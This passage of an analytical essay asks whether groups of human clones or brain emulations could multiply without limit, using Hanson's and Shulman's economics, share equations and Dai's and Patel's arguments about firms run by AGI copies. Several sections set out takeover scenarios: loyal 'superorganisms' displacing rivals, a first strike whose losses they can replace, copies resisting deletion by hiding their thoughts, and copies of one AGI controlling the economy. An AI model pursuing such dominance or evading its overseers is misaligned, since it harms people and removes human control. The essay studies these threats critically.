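# Could a Group of Copies Multiply Without Limit? Cloning, Uploading and the Checks Imposed by Rivals

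## The argument, and what cloning and uploading can do

Human cloning and mind uploading are two ways one person might become many. A clone develops from another organism's genome. It shares the original's genes but none of its memories, and it has to grow up. An upload (also called a brain emulation or "em") would be a human mind running as software, based on a detailed scan of a brain. All the clones or uploads descended from one original form a copy group, whether or not they cooperate.

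The worry about copy groups is that one of them might use its influence to make more members, and the new members to gain more influence. Most of the material comes from two papers. The economist Robin Hanson, or Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what cheap copying would do to population and wages. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked what would follow if the copies were loyal to one another. Together the two papers yield an argument with four premises:

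1. Copying is cheap.
2. Copies share aims and act as one.
3. Acting as one brings power over resources and rules.
4. That power buys more copying.

The last premise leads back to the first, so a group that has completed the loop once can repeat it with more members. Biologists would recognise this pattern from replicators, which are things that get copied and whose own features affect how many copies arise. A gene is a replicator, and so would be an upload whose eagerness to have copies affects how many there are.

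Neither Hanson nor Shulman sets out the argument in this form, and Hanson accepts only part of it. He thought copying would be cheap. Because copies need no upbringing or training, he wrote, an upload population could grow as fast as factories turned out new brains and bodies, provided somebody paid the factories. He did not take a position on whether copies would be united, writing that some families of copies might be very loyal while others "fight constantly". The claim of unity comes from Shulman, who argued that copies of one saved mind could solve problems of collective action without any law to hold them together. Such copies start out with the same motives, their makers can test those motives at length, and the copies can agree to be deleted before experience changes them.

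The premise about power applies to both markets and politics. Shulman pointed out that where everyone earns barely enough to exist, a lineage with even a modest lead in productivity can outbid the others for hardware. Hanson observed that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once a man can copy himself, and that a large copy family could easily find a candidate to represent it.

Hanson argues that a few uploads who are each willing to be copied are enough to cause a population explosion, even if they don't act together. Unity therefore matters less to the number of copies than to whether one group ends up in charge of them.

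### What "without limit" could mean

A group of copies cannot literally multiply without limit, because every copy takes up matter and uses energy. Space holds more of both, but nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within reach grow far more slowly than a population that keeps doubling.

A more modest claim is that the group grows to whatever physical limit exists, and that nothing stops it earlier, whether law, competitors or its own reluctance. Hanson comes close to this claim, since he expected the explosion of uploads to continue until they could barely support themselves.

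The phrase can also refer to the group's share, which grows until the group has displaced every rival. Displacing every rival and reaching the physical limit are independent. Ten thousand copy groups could fill the world to its physical limit while each held only a tiny share. One group could also drive out all the others and then choose to stop far below what the hardware could support. Shulman's claim is about shares, but it is weaker than total displacement. He expected self-sacrificing copy groups "of one sort or another" to dominate an unregulated market, and there could be many such groups.

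The main writers disagree mostly about displacement. They disagree about whether a united group would outgrow its rivals, whether rival copies would limit it to a share, and whether the law should limit copying.

### A clone starts as a baby, an upload as an adult

Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* outlines how a laboratory would clone a person. It would take DNA from a mature cell, probably a skin cell, and put it into a donor's egg with the nucleus removed. The egg would begin to develop in a test tube and then go into a woman's womb. The result is an infant whom somebody has to spend some twenty years raising, and the adult has his own schooling and friends. A good contract lawyer's clone may have the aptitude but knows no law, and he doesn't inherit any loyalty to the other clones. A clone group that wanted to act as one would have to raise its members to be loyal, much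 as families and churches do now, with the same mixed results.

Hanson imagined uploading as a process in which scientists learn to identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and to model well enough how each unit changes state in response to the others. They then take a particular brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They don't need to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

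Once the model runs, it can be copied by reading out its state and writing it into more hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds start out identical and then diverge. A copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law the same afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) contrasts this speed with the nine months it takes to produce a baby, and concludes that population changes which would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

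Only the later copies have the low price, because the first upload of a person requires a scan. Hanson thought this difference in cost could matter a great deal. If scanning stayed expensive while copying was cheap, "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs. This kind of displacement would depend on arriving early and would not require loyalty.

### Where the two technologies stand in 2026

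Primates can be cloned, but with difficulty. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*, a 2021 review, dates the first two macaques cloned from body cells to 2018. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports five monkeys born from 325 cloned embryos placed in 65 surrogate mothers, or one birth for every 65 embryos and 13 surrogates. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024) reports a cloned rhesus monkey, produced only after the researchers moved the inner cells of the cloned embryo into the outer layer, or trophoblast, of an embryo conceived with sperm.

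Human cloning has stopped at embryos. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013, but Mitalipov said in Popular Science's *Scientists Create First Cloned Human Embryo* that reproductive cloning was not the team's focus. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely wrote in STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020) that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had used the method behind Dolly the sheep to clone a person. *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* (Dushyanthen, 2026) still describes the method as inefficient and costly, and human cloning as off-limits. A separate question is whether a line of clones stays healthy when each generation is cloned from the last, as researchers have tried with mice.

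Brain emulation is much further off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The copying argument needs emulations because a copy that resembles the lawyer only in its outputs may not share her skills or loyalties.

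An emulation needs a wiring diagram, and complete ones exist only for small animals. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the largest to date, that of a male fruit fly, this September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. Mapping it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that mapping them "is not yet possible".

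The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstruction cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and around $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. At the zebrafish price, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, which is probably an underestimate because mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

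An emulation also needs data on how the connected cells behave, not just how they are wired. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at the resolution of single cells and single spikes. The same researchers doubt that this will be feasible in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would have to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

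In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed a full fruit fly emulation in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not yet released the link between brain and body, which was the new part. After the September map came out, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into the videos in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human simulation is "likely a few decades away".

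Even with a finished scan, copies would be expensive at today's prices. In a web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. The large graphics processors they take as the current state of the art hold 288 gigabytes each, so holding one person in memory would take between about 3,500 and 10,400 of them, and each further copy would need as many again. The premise that copying is cheap is therefore a forecast about hardware prices, and Hanson and Shulman both treat it as one.

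### Doubling, and what brings it to an end

A population grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it numbers

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A group of 1,000 must grow eight-million-fold to reach 8 billion, roughly the present human population. That takes about 23 doublings, because 2 to the power 23 is about 8.4 million. Cloning and uploading differ in how long each doubling takes. A clone group that doubled once every 25-year generation would need about 575 years, while an upload group that doubled every month would need 23 months.

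The figure for clones is, if anything, optimistic. The last doubling alone would require four billion births, which would take some 52 billion surrogates at the success rate of the macaque experiment. That rate would surely improve, but even a perfect method would need a pregnancy for every clone, and a group of men would have to persuade outsiders to carry all of them. Five centuries would also give other people ample time to respond.

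The one-month doubling time for uploads is an illustration, at the fast end of the range. It is supported by Shulman's remark, based on Hanson's economic models, that economies with emulated workers might double "every few weeks or less". Those models also give much slower results, which the next part of this section discusses.

No population doubles forever. Ecologists call the largest population that the available resources can sustain the carrying capacity, usually written K. In the simplest model the growth rate shrinks as the population approaches it:

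dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. K is fixed for bacteria in a dish, but uploads could raise it as they approached it by building more and better computers and power stations. Their population could double every month only as long as they could keep raising K.

Hanson did not use the term, but he described two limits that have the same effect, both of which depend on how wages change. Growth would reach what he called a values limit if almost no capable upload thought copies were worth making at the going wage. It would reach a subsistence limit if wages fell to the least that uploads could live on.

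### How copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for company. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy can earn enough to have a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt and repay the price of her hardware out of her fees. The lawyer therefore keeps agreeing to new copies, who all compete for the same legal work. Unless somebody stops her, she continues until pay has dropped to the least she would accept. By then many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of the remaining lawyers are copies of her.

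This process stops when wages reach subsistence, the level that just covers the cost of staying alive. For an upload, that is mainly the cost of running its hardware. Shulman described the same process in terms of the price of computing. As long as renting a machine costs less than an emulation can earn on it, somebody will make another copy, until falling wages and the price of computing are equal.

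Suppose the daily wage in some trade is 100 divided by the square root of N, where N is the number of copies working in it, and each copy's hardware costs 10 a day.

| Copies | Daily wage of each | Wages of all | Hardware for all | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 64 | 12.50 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

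Copying stops at N = 100, where the wage equals the cost of hardware. The 101st copy could not pay for itself.

The same numbers show why Hanson did not expect people's present values to limit copying. An upload who insisted on 12.50 a day, to have a little to spend on herself, would stop at 64 copies. Another who was content with 10 would undercut her and keep making copies to take the remaining work. The population would come to consist of those who accept the lowest pay. Hanson thought lenders would speed this up by seeking out the people whose copies were most likely to repay.

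The ceiling that wages set on copying also rises when computers get cheaper or the economy grows. If hardware falls to 5 a day, copying in this example continues until N = 400. If demand for the work doubles instead, so that the wage is 200 divided by the square root of N, copying also stops at 400.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a later paper by Hanson, puts this into a standard growth model. Output depends on technology, capital, ordinary computers and labour, where labour is the sum of human workers and the machine minds (uploads or artificial intelligences) that can replace them. Investors choose between ordinary computers and machine minds according to which earns the higher return, so the two returns must end up equal. Wages then have to fall along with computer prices. If those prices halve every two years and the other assumptions are cautious, world output doubles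 every 18 months, compared with every 16 years without machine minds. Giving computers and capital a somewhat larger role reduces the doubling time to under six months.

The model also implies a doubling time for the workers themselves. Output grows at about 45% a year while the wage falls at about 35%, so the number of workers must grow at about 80%, doubling about every ten months. At that pace 23 doublings take about 20 years, which is much longer than 23 months but far shorter than 575 years. This rate applies to the whole machine workforce, and one copy group would match it only if it kept its share of the workforce.

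People without copies could end up worse or better off. Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages just high enough to cover a machine's upkeep may be too low for a human to live on. Hanson had argued earlier that total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in it could stop working and still grow richer. He also allowed that human wages might keep rising if customers continued to pay extra to be served by humans. All of this assumes that employers still need human minds. Hanson's 1994 scenario has uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence, and he thought that affordable machines of that kind would end the upload era.

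The wage mechanism poses a problem for the four premises. At 100 copies, the group in the example earns 1,000 a day and spends all of it on staying switched on, so it has nothing left to buy hardware, influence or more copies. If the copies decided together how many to make, they would stop at 25 and have 250 a day to spare, because each further copy would add less to the group's earnings than it cost to run. Hanson expected some families to "formally centralize" such decisions, and Shulman thought that copies with shared and stable values could limit their numbers in this way without help from the law. Within a single trade, a group that acts together therefore has a reason to make fewer copies.

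The restraint pays only while no outsider can enter the trade. If wages were 20 and hardware cost 10, a rival lineage would make copies of itself to do the same work, and the surplus would disappear. A group with rivals therefore tends to have many members and little money, and its power has to come from owning the hardware, being more productive than the others, or votes, rather than from wages. Hanson wrote that uploads who copied themselves wildly because they liked having copies would gain in numbers for a while, but in the long run would lose out in both wealth and population to lineages that treated each new copy as an investment.

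## The view that a united copy group would outgrow its rivals

Competition leaves copies with barely enough to pay for their hardware, so a group can displace its rivals only if it gets more out of each machine than they do. Shulman argued that a group of related uploads could do this if each member were willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. He called such a group a superorganism, and compared it to a colony of social insects and to the cells of a body in the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). A honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a person to defend her colony.

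Evolution favours self-sacrifice more strongly when a group gains more from it. Shulman thought groups of uploads would gain a great deal from it, because many of the ways to make uploads productive involve deleting them in large numbers.

### Working only at one's best

People's output varies over the day because they tire, lose concentration, get bored with repetitive work and sleep. Shulman cites research on rest breaks in computer work and on medical errors during extended shifts. An employer gets the average of a human worker's good and bad hours, but someone running an upload could save her state at regular intervals, find the moment at which she worked best, and start every job from there. Each copy would finish its job within the hour, and a fresh copy would then replace it on the same machine for the next job.

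Suppose an upload lawyer runs for 24 hours a day, works for eight of them, and averages 60% of her best speed while working. Her machine then yields 4.8 hours of her best work a day. The same machine running one peak copy after another yields 24 hours, or five times as much. Shulman estimated a "severalfold" gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the lawyer would first read the whole file. Her employer would then save her again, and copies of that version would each draft one clause.

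The method's drawback, which Shulman's snapshots only partly remove, is that the lawyer who does the thousandth job remembers none of the previous 999. She learns nothing from them unless somebody keeps one of the copies who did those jobs. Work that divides into short, separate pieces suits peak copies better than a negotiation in which each hour depends on the one before.

### Training by mass experiment

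Peak copying raises output once, whereas gains from training can build on one another, so Shulman thought training mattered more. A group could take thousands or millions of copies of one upload, teach them by different methods, test them, and keep the best as the template for the next round, deleting the rest to free their hardware. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the few that might make the copy more productive would be enough.

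Adding more copies to the experiment brings diminishing returns. If the results of training followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies would typically finish about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand times as many copies would increase the winner's lead over the average by only about half. Repeating the experiment brings a larger gain, because each round starts with the winner of the last.

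Whether this helps one group against the others depends on what the group discovers. A better way to teach contract law might work on any lawyer, in which case rivals could buy it, steal it or work it out for themselves. But a method that works only because of a quirk in one person's brain is useless to other lineages. Shulman wrote that superorganisms would gain a greater cumulative advantage the more such methods depended on the individual, but he did not estimate how many would.

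Clones could do a slow version of the same thing. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines clans of clones who learn about their shared health, tastes and tactics from one another's lives. If the clan is prone to coeliac disease, parents watch for it from birth. The clan guards its secrets, which for an elite clan may be worth more than its genes. But each experiment takes a lifetime, and nobody can restore a failed clone to an earlier state.

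### Testing loyalty

An employer can't be sure how a trusted human employee would respond to an offer he has never received, but with uploads the employer could try the offer on a copy. Shulman proposed studying copies through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. After testing a few hundred copies, the group could delete them and hire another from the same saved state. The new copy would have the same motives but no memory of the tests, and so could not tell a staged bribe from a real one.

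Observing the software may help less than Shulman hoped. The makers of an upload, as Hanson described them, could record every cell in the lawyer's brain without being able to identify her loyalties. Staged tests avoid this problem because they rely only on her behaviour.

Shulman thought trusted copies would be most useful where contracts and courts do little good, as in politics or in guarding valuable software against pirates. He also imagined them as officials, soldiers and police, numerous enough to assign one to watch each of the other residents. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work.

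### Who would agree to be deleted?

Each of these methods fails if the copies resist deletion. A copied lawyer who learns that she is the 400th test subject and ranked 212th might hide, bargain or sabotage the experiment. Shulman supposed that uploads who cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Their owners would have to guard them, and the copies would have good reason to hide their thoughts.

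Shulman believed that some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, rather than identity itself. Someone who agrees may think that being replaced by a copy from last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers on Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies.

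The teleportation survey is weak evidence about superorganisms, as Shulman partly concedes. A teleported traveller has a successor who remembers stepping into the machine. When a copy working as a lawyer is deleted after an hour, the remaining copies remember her life up to that hour but not the hour itself. Someone could therefore believe that people survive teleportation and still refuse to be deleted so that another copy can use the computer.

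Other motives could have the same effect. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies remained to take up her projects. Someone who cares only about results might give up her place to a copy who could do more good. Shulman also pointed out that even a selfish original has a reason to make her copies care for one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she does best when neither will harm the other to get ahead.

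Whoever chose the first people to upload could look for this willingness as well as skill, and training could strengthen it. A few suitable people would be enough to found very large groups, so opinion polls are a poor guide to what most uploads would think.

Hanson agrees with much of this. In 1994 he expected evolution to favour uploads who saw losing a copy as little worse than forgetting what they did at a party while drunk. In his later book *The Age of Em*, most uploads are temporary copies who are deleted after one short task. If ordinary competitors also use short-lived copies, a superorganism gains a lead only by doing so more cheaply, with fewer guards and less resistance. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that contracts agreed before copying could achieve most of that without loyalty.

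### How a small lead can drive out rivals

Today, a lawyer who does 5% more work than her neighbour earns slightly more, and both can afford to eat. Uploads on subsistence wages have no money to spare. In the earlier example, the daily wage was 100 divided by the square root of the number of copies, so 100 copies each earned 10 a day, all of which they spent on hardware.

Suppose a new lineage arrives whose members each do 1.05 times as much work as a rival. A member earns 10.50 a day on a machine where a rival earns 10, so she can offer 10.20 in rent, which the rival can't match, and still make a profit. If the new lineage keeps copying itself for as long as its members can cover their rent, it reaches 105 members, who do as much work as 110 rivals would. A rival who tried to return would then earn about 9.52 a day, too little to cover her rent.

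This is Shulman's mechanism, although the numbers are not his. It works only against rivals who depend on wages, because an upload who owns her hardware, or has savings to rent it, can keep running even when the more productive lineage takes all the work.

Shulman did not say how fast the displacement would happen. In a perfect rental market it could be almost immediate, since every machine would go to the higher bidder as soon as its lease ran out. Leases, customers' habits and the time needed to learn each job would slow it down. Biologists model this slower kind of replacement with a simple equation.

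### The share equation

Let a copy group multiply by a factor a in each period and its rivals by a factor b. The ratio of the group's numbers to theirs is then multiplied by a/b every period. Writing R for that ratio and w for a/b,

R(t) = R(0) × w^t,

and the group's share of the whole population is R/(1 + R). *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses the same formula to measure competition between two strains of a bacterium that lives inside fruit fly cells.

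If the group starts with 1% of the population and grows 5% faster than its rivals each period, w is 1.05. The ratio of members to rivals starts at 1 to 99 and must reach 99 to 1 for the group to make up 99% of the population, so it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes log(9,801) / log(1.05), or about 188, periods.

Most of that time passes without much drama. The group has about 10% of the population after 50 periods and half after 94. By the 150th period it has 94%. The length of the takeover depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

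| Growth advantage per period | Periods to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 924 |
| 5% | 188 |
| 10% | 96 |
| 50% | 23 |
| 100% | 13 |

Gaining 5% on their rivals 188 times would take uploads just under 16 years if each gain took a month, and clones 4,700 years if each took a 25-year generation.

The equation describes shares of the population and doesn't determine its total size. The rivals could double every month and still shrink to 1% of the population if the group grew slightly faster. A 5% lead in productivity, meaning output per machine, is also not the same as a 5% lead in growth, which depends on how quickly the group can turn that output into new members.

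### The assumption behind the takeover

The result of 188 periods assumes that w never changes, which means that members have the same advantage over their rivals when they make up 90% of the population as when they make up 1%.

*On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives the conditions under which biologists can treat such an advantage as constant. The two types must not affect each other's growth, and the effect of selection must not depend on how crowded the population is. Crowding can slow the growth of both types without changing the advantage, but only if the type that grows faster at first can also sustain a larger population. Shulman's lineage meets that last condition in the example above, where the same hardware price and demand for work support 105 of its members but only 100 of its rivals.

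The condition about interaction is harder to meet, since copy groups trade with one another, imitate one another and compete for the same customers. Suppose a group's advantage is 5% while it is rare, but shrinks steadily as the group grows and disappears when it reaches 30% of the population. The group then approaches 30% and stays there indefinitely. Its members are no less productive than before, but they no longer have an advantage over their rivals.

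A defender of Shulman's view can reply that the advantage might grow with size. Training costs about the same no matter how many copies use the results. If a training programme costs $1 million and raises each copy's earnings by $1 a day, a group of 10,000 recovers the cost in 100 days and a group of a million recovers it in one. The larger group can then afford better experiments, which widen its lead.

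To outgrow its rivals, a group must also keep its lead. Shulman expected that in a crowded market "any nontrivial increase in productivity" would let a superorganism expand enormously, while one that fell behind might no longer cover its costs. He worried that this would push groups to make risky changes to their own minds. It also means a group halfway through its takeover can lose everything to a rival with a better method. Constant innovation could therefore keep superorganisms in charge of the economy even if no particular one stayed dominant.

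### A war in which one side doesn't mind dying

A group might also gain its share all at once, by force. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. Whichever attacks first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, so few would want to start such a war. For the superorganisms, losing 90% of their members would be no worse than the deletions they carry out every day, because they could make replacements using hardware captured from the enemy.

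The recovery could be quick. A population reduced to a tenth needs about 3.3 doublings to regain its former size. If it doubled every three weeks, that would take about ten weeks.

The example shows why deterrence might fail against such an opponent. A threat to kill most of the attackers works only if they object to those deaths. But Shulman assumes that the first strike succeeds completely, and uploads would be unusually hard to destroy completely because they can keep saved copies in many places. The attacker also needs working factories and power stations to rebuild. Hanson, writing 16 years earlier, saw no clear military implications in uploading apart from the speed of the change. He thought soldiers with backups would be cheap labour and had little bearing on whether attack would cost more than defence.

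The logic also looks worse for superorganisms when they face each other. Neither side then fears losing nine-tenths of its members, and each knows the other might strike first. Shulman thought such groups could still reach agreements through joint inspection, so his argument does not require perpetual war.

### Firms without conflicting interests

Shulman's argument is mainly about what loyal copies can do that others can't. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, makes a related argument about how many workers one organisation can usefully contain. He focuses on copies of a single AGI (artificial general intelligence, software that could do the full range of human mental work) that all try to do what the same person wants.

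Firms have good reasons to grow. A large one can spread the cost of a design or a factory over more sales, and its network becomes more useful as more people join. Two monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one firm has a monopoly on a chip that costs 20 to make, and another has a monopoly on the computer that needs it. The number of computers sold is 100 minus the price, and there are no other costs. The chip maker earns the most by charging 60. The computer maker then charges 80, and they sell 20 computers for a joint profit of 1,200. If they merge, the computer division gets its chips at cost. The merged firm charges 60, sells 40 computers and makes 1,600, so customers and owners both gain.

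Firms nevertheless stop growing at some size, and Dai argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees pursue their own careers, managers check up on them, and departments tell head office whatever will protect their budgets. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when the person doing the work wants something different from the person paying for it. Copies that shared one aim would have no reason to mislead each other, so a copy who needed to know the real cost of a project could ask another and expect an honest answer.

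Suppose each worker adds 10 to a firm's output, and coordination costs 0.01 times the square of the number of workers. The firm's surplus is then highest at 500 workers. Removing nine-tenths of the coordination cost raises the best size to 5,000, but growth beyond that still reduces the surplus because the remaining cost also rises with the square of the number of workers. Dai wrote that he did not see why the most efficient economy wouldn't have copies of one AGI controlling everything. That would follow only if the remaining costs stopped growing faster than the firm.

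The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed this point in an exchange with Dai. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Loyal copies would still have to explain things to one another. Dai answered that a united firm could let its divisions run like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only in the rare cases when coordination was worthwhile. Shah wondered how such a firm would recognise a bad division without competitors to compare it with, but he came away more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem.

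Neither of them had measurements, and Dai acknowledged the danger of relying on theory. He noted that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale for his own argument. He still expected competition between countries to favour centralisation.

### A company staffed by copies of its chief executive

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the inside of such an organisation in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He said he was 25% confident that the picture was roughly right, and that it was about artificial minds rather than emulations of existing people.

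In Patel's account, a company that owns one outstanding artificial engineer can run a million copies of her. It pays for her training only once, so it can afford to give her decades of expertise. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Management changes even more. Patel imagines an artificial version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every product and every line of code. A central version then absorbs what the others have learned, and the company acts almost like a single mind.

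Branwen asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves until their descendants run every industry, and answered that the people who make them up are hard to copy. A company made of software could open a branch with the same skills, habits and judgement as its headquarters. Patel expected this to speed up selection among companies, since the successful ones could pass on what made them successful.

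Patel used the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to argue that such companies would be large. Coase held that firms exist because hiring and bargaining anew for every job is expensive, and that they grow when organising work internally becomes cheaper. Perfect communication between copies would make it much cheaper. Even so, Patel did not think that one company would inevitably absorb the economy. A planner needs an outside measure of whether its plans work, and companies get theirs from profits and losses in the market. That measure weakens as a company takes over more of the market. If he is right, the advantage assumed in the share equation would shrink as the group grew.

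### Which of these advantages would uploads have?

Uploads could have most of the advantages of copying. A group could duplicate a trained lawyer, a good manager or a whole office. Hanson suggested in 1994 that teams that worked well might be copied together, as "team families". The group would also spread the cost of training over more copies, as Patel's company does.

The ability to merge copies does not extend to uploads. To combine two lawyers' memories in one head, the makers of uploads would have to understand how the brain stores memories. Hanson placed the merging of copies after the end of the upload era, when people might know enough about the brain to modify it substantially. Until then, copies who had learned different things would have to share their knowledge through conversation, memos and meetings. Alternatively, the group could keep only the copy who had learned the most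 and lose what the others had learned.

Patel's slimmed-down specialists raise the same difficulty. He imagines saving computing power by removing what a worker doesn't need. But the upload of a lawyer includes her memories of childhood, her taste in music and everything else in her brain, and the group has to use computing power to run all of it.

Dai himself explained why his argument holds only in a weaker form. The best upload for surgery and the best for contract law are probably copies of different people, with different values. A group can use the best person for each task and accept some conflict, or use copies of one loyal person for everything and accept mediocre work in some tasks. Dai thought copies of an AGI could specialise while keeping the same aims, so he expected upload superorganisms to stay smaller than artificial ones, although he allowed that the more elaborate methods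 of coordinating uploads might bring them close in size.

Mass training could narrow the gap by turning one lawyer into thousands of competent surgeons. But they might still be worse than copies of a gifted surgeon, and where wages are at subsistence, even slightly worse workers would lose the work. On this reasoning, a single lineage could most easily dominate one trade or a few related ones. To take over the whole economy, it would need a general advantage large enough to outweigh everyone else's particular talents.

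### Why a winning group might stop copying

A united group has a further reason to limit its numbers, because experiments cost money. A lineage that copied itself freely would keep too little of the value of its improvements to pay for the next round of experiments. A software company relies on copyright to limit copying. Shulman's superorganism could instead "refrain from excess reproduction" by agreement among its members, and spend the profit on more experiments or other projects.

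The earlier example gave 25 copies for a group alone in its trade and 100 under free competition. Between these extremes lie cases with a few rival groups, each limiting its own numbers but unable to limit the others'. Economists usually model this by letting each group choose its best size given the sizes of the rest, an approach known as Cournot competition. With equally productive groups, the results are as follows:

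| Groups in the trade | Copies in all | Copies in each group | Each group's share | Daily surplus of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 250 |
| 2 | 56 | 28 | 50% | 94 |
| 5 | 81 | 16 | 20% | 18 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 5 |
| Very many | 100 | very few | close to 0% | close to 0 |

Rivals raise the total number of copies while reducing each group's share. Adding a second group more than doubles the population and makes the first group slightly larger, because the second group bears some of the loss from each extra copy the first group makes. If customers hire whoever is cheapest and the groups compete by cutting their rates, two groups are enough to lower the wage to 10 and raise the total to 100.

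A superorganism that has driven out its rivals therefore can't shrink freely. If the lineage whose members do 5% more work cut its numbers to 25, wages would rise and the rivals would return from their saved files. To keep them out, it has to hold the wage for a rival's work just below 10, which takes about 95 members. Each member earns roughly 10.50 and has 0.50 left over, so the group makes a surplus of about 48 a day, all of it due to its lead in productivity.

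If the group can forbid others to copy themselves, or owns all the hardware they would run on, it can cut back to about 26 members and collect more than 260 a day. A group that wants money would therefore use its power over the rules to have fewer members in the trade, contrary to the argument's fourth premise. It would keep multiplying only if it valued copies for their own sake or had other work for them, perhaps in new trades or an army.

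## The view that rival copies would limit every group

A group can cut back to 26 well-paid members only after it has shut out everyone else, and Hanson doubts that any group would manage that. He expects a few copy groups, which he calls clans, to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each kind of product. A clan might have billions of members and still be only one of several suppliers in each of the few trades it works in.

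Hanson agrees with Shulman that wages would fall close to the cost of hardware, copies would take most people's jobs, and less productive clans would disappear. They disagree about whether the winning clans would go on to absorb one another.

### The best lawyer is rarely the best surgeon

Today the second-best lawyer has clients because the best one is busy. Once the best lawyer can copy herself, clients will need another reason to hire the second-best.

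Hanson estimated the gap between them in *Boost For Being Best*, a post with draft text for the 2018 paperback of his book. If 10 billion people were drawn at random from a bell curve of ability, the best would on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, the second-best 0.147 below that, and the third another 0.075 down. He converted these gaps into productivity using the spread of present-day wages, in which each standard deviation multiplies pay by roughly the same factor. The best person in the world at a task would then produce four to five times as much as the median person, but only slightly over 3% more than the runner-up and 5% more than the third.

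Among people who earn just enough to pay for their hardware, a 3% lead can win a whole trade. On Hanson's figures, then, rivals in the same trade have little protection, but people in other trades are protected because the best of 10 billion people at contract law will hardly ever be the best at surgery too.

The same method applies to a clan of lawyers trying to move into surgery. The table is based on the assumption that the best surgeon does 4.5 times as much as the median person would.

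| The lawyer's natural standing as a surgeon | Output of the best surgeon relative to hers |
|---|---|
| Second in the world | 1.03 times |
| One in a million | 1.5 times |
| One in 10,000 | 1.9 times |
| One in 100 | 2.6 times |
| Average | 4.5 times |

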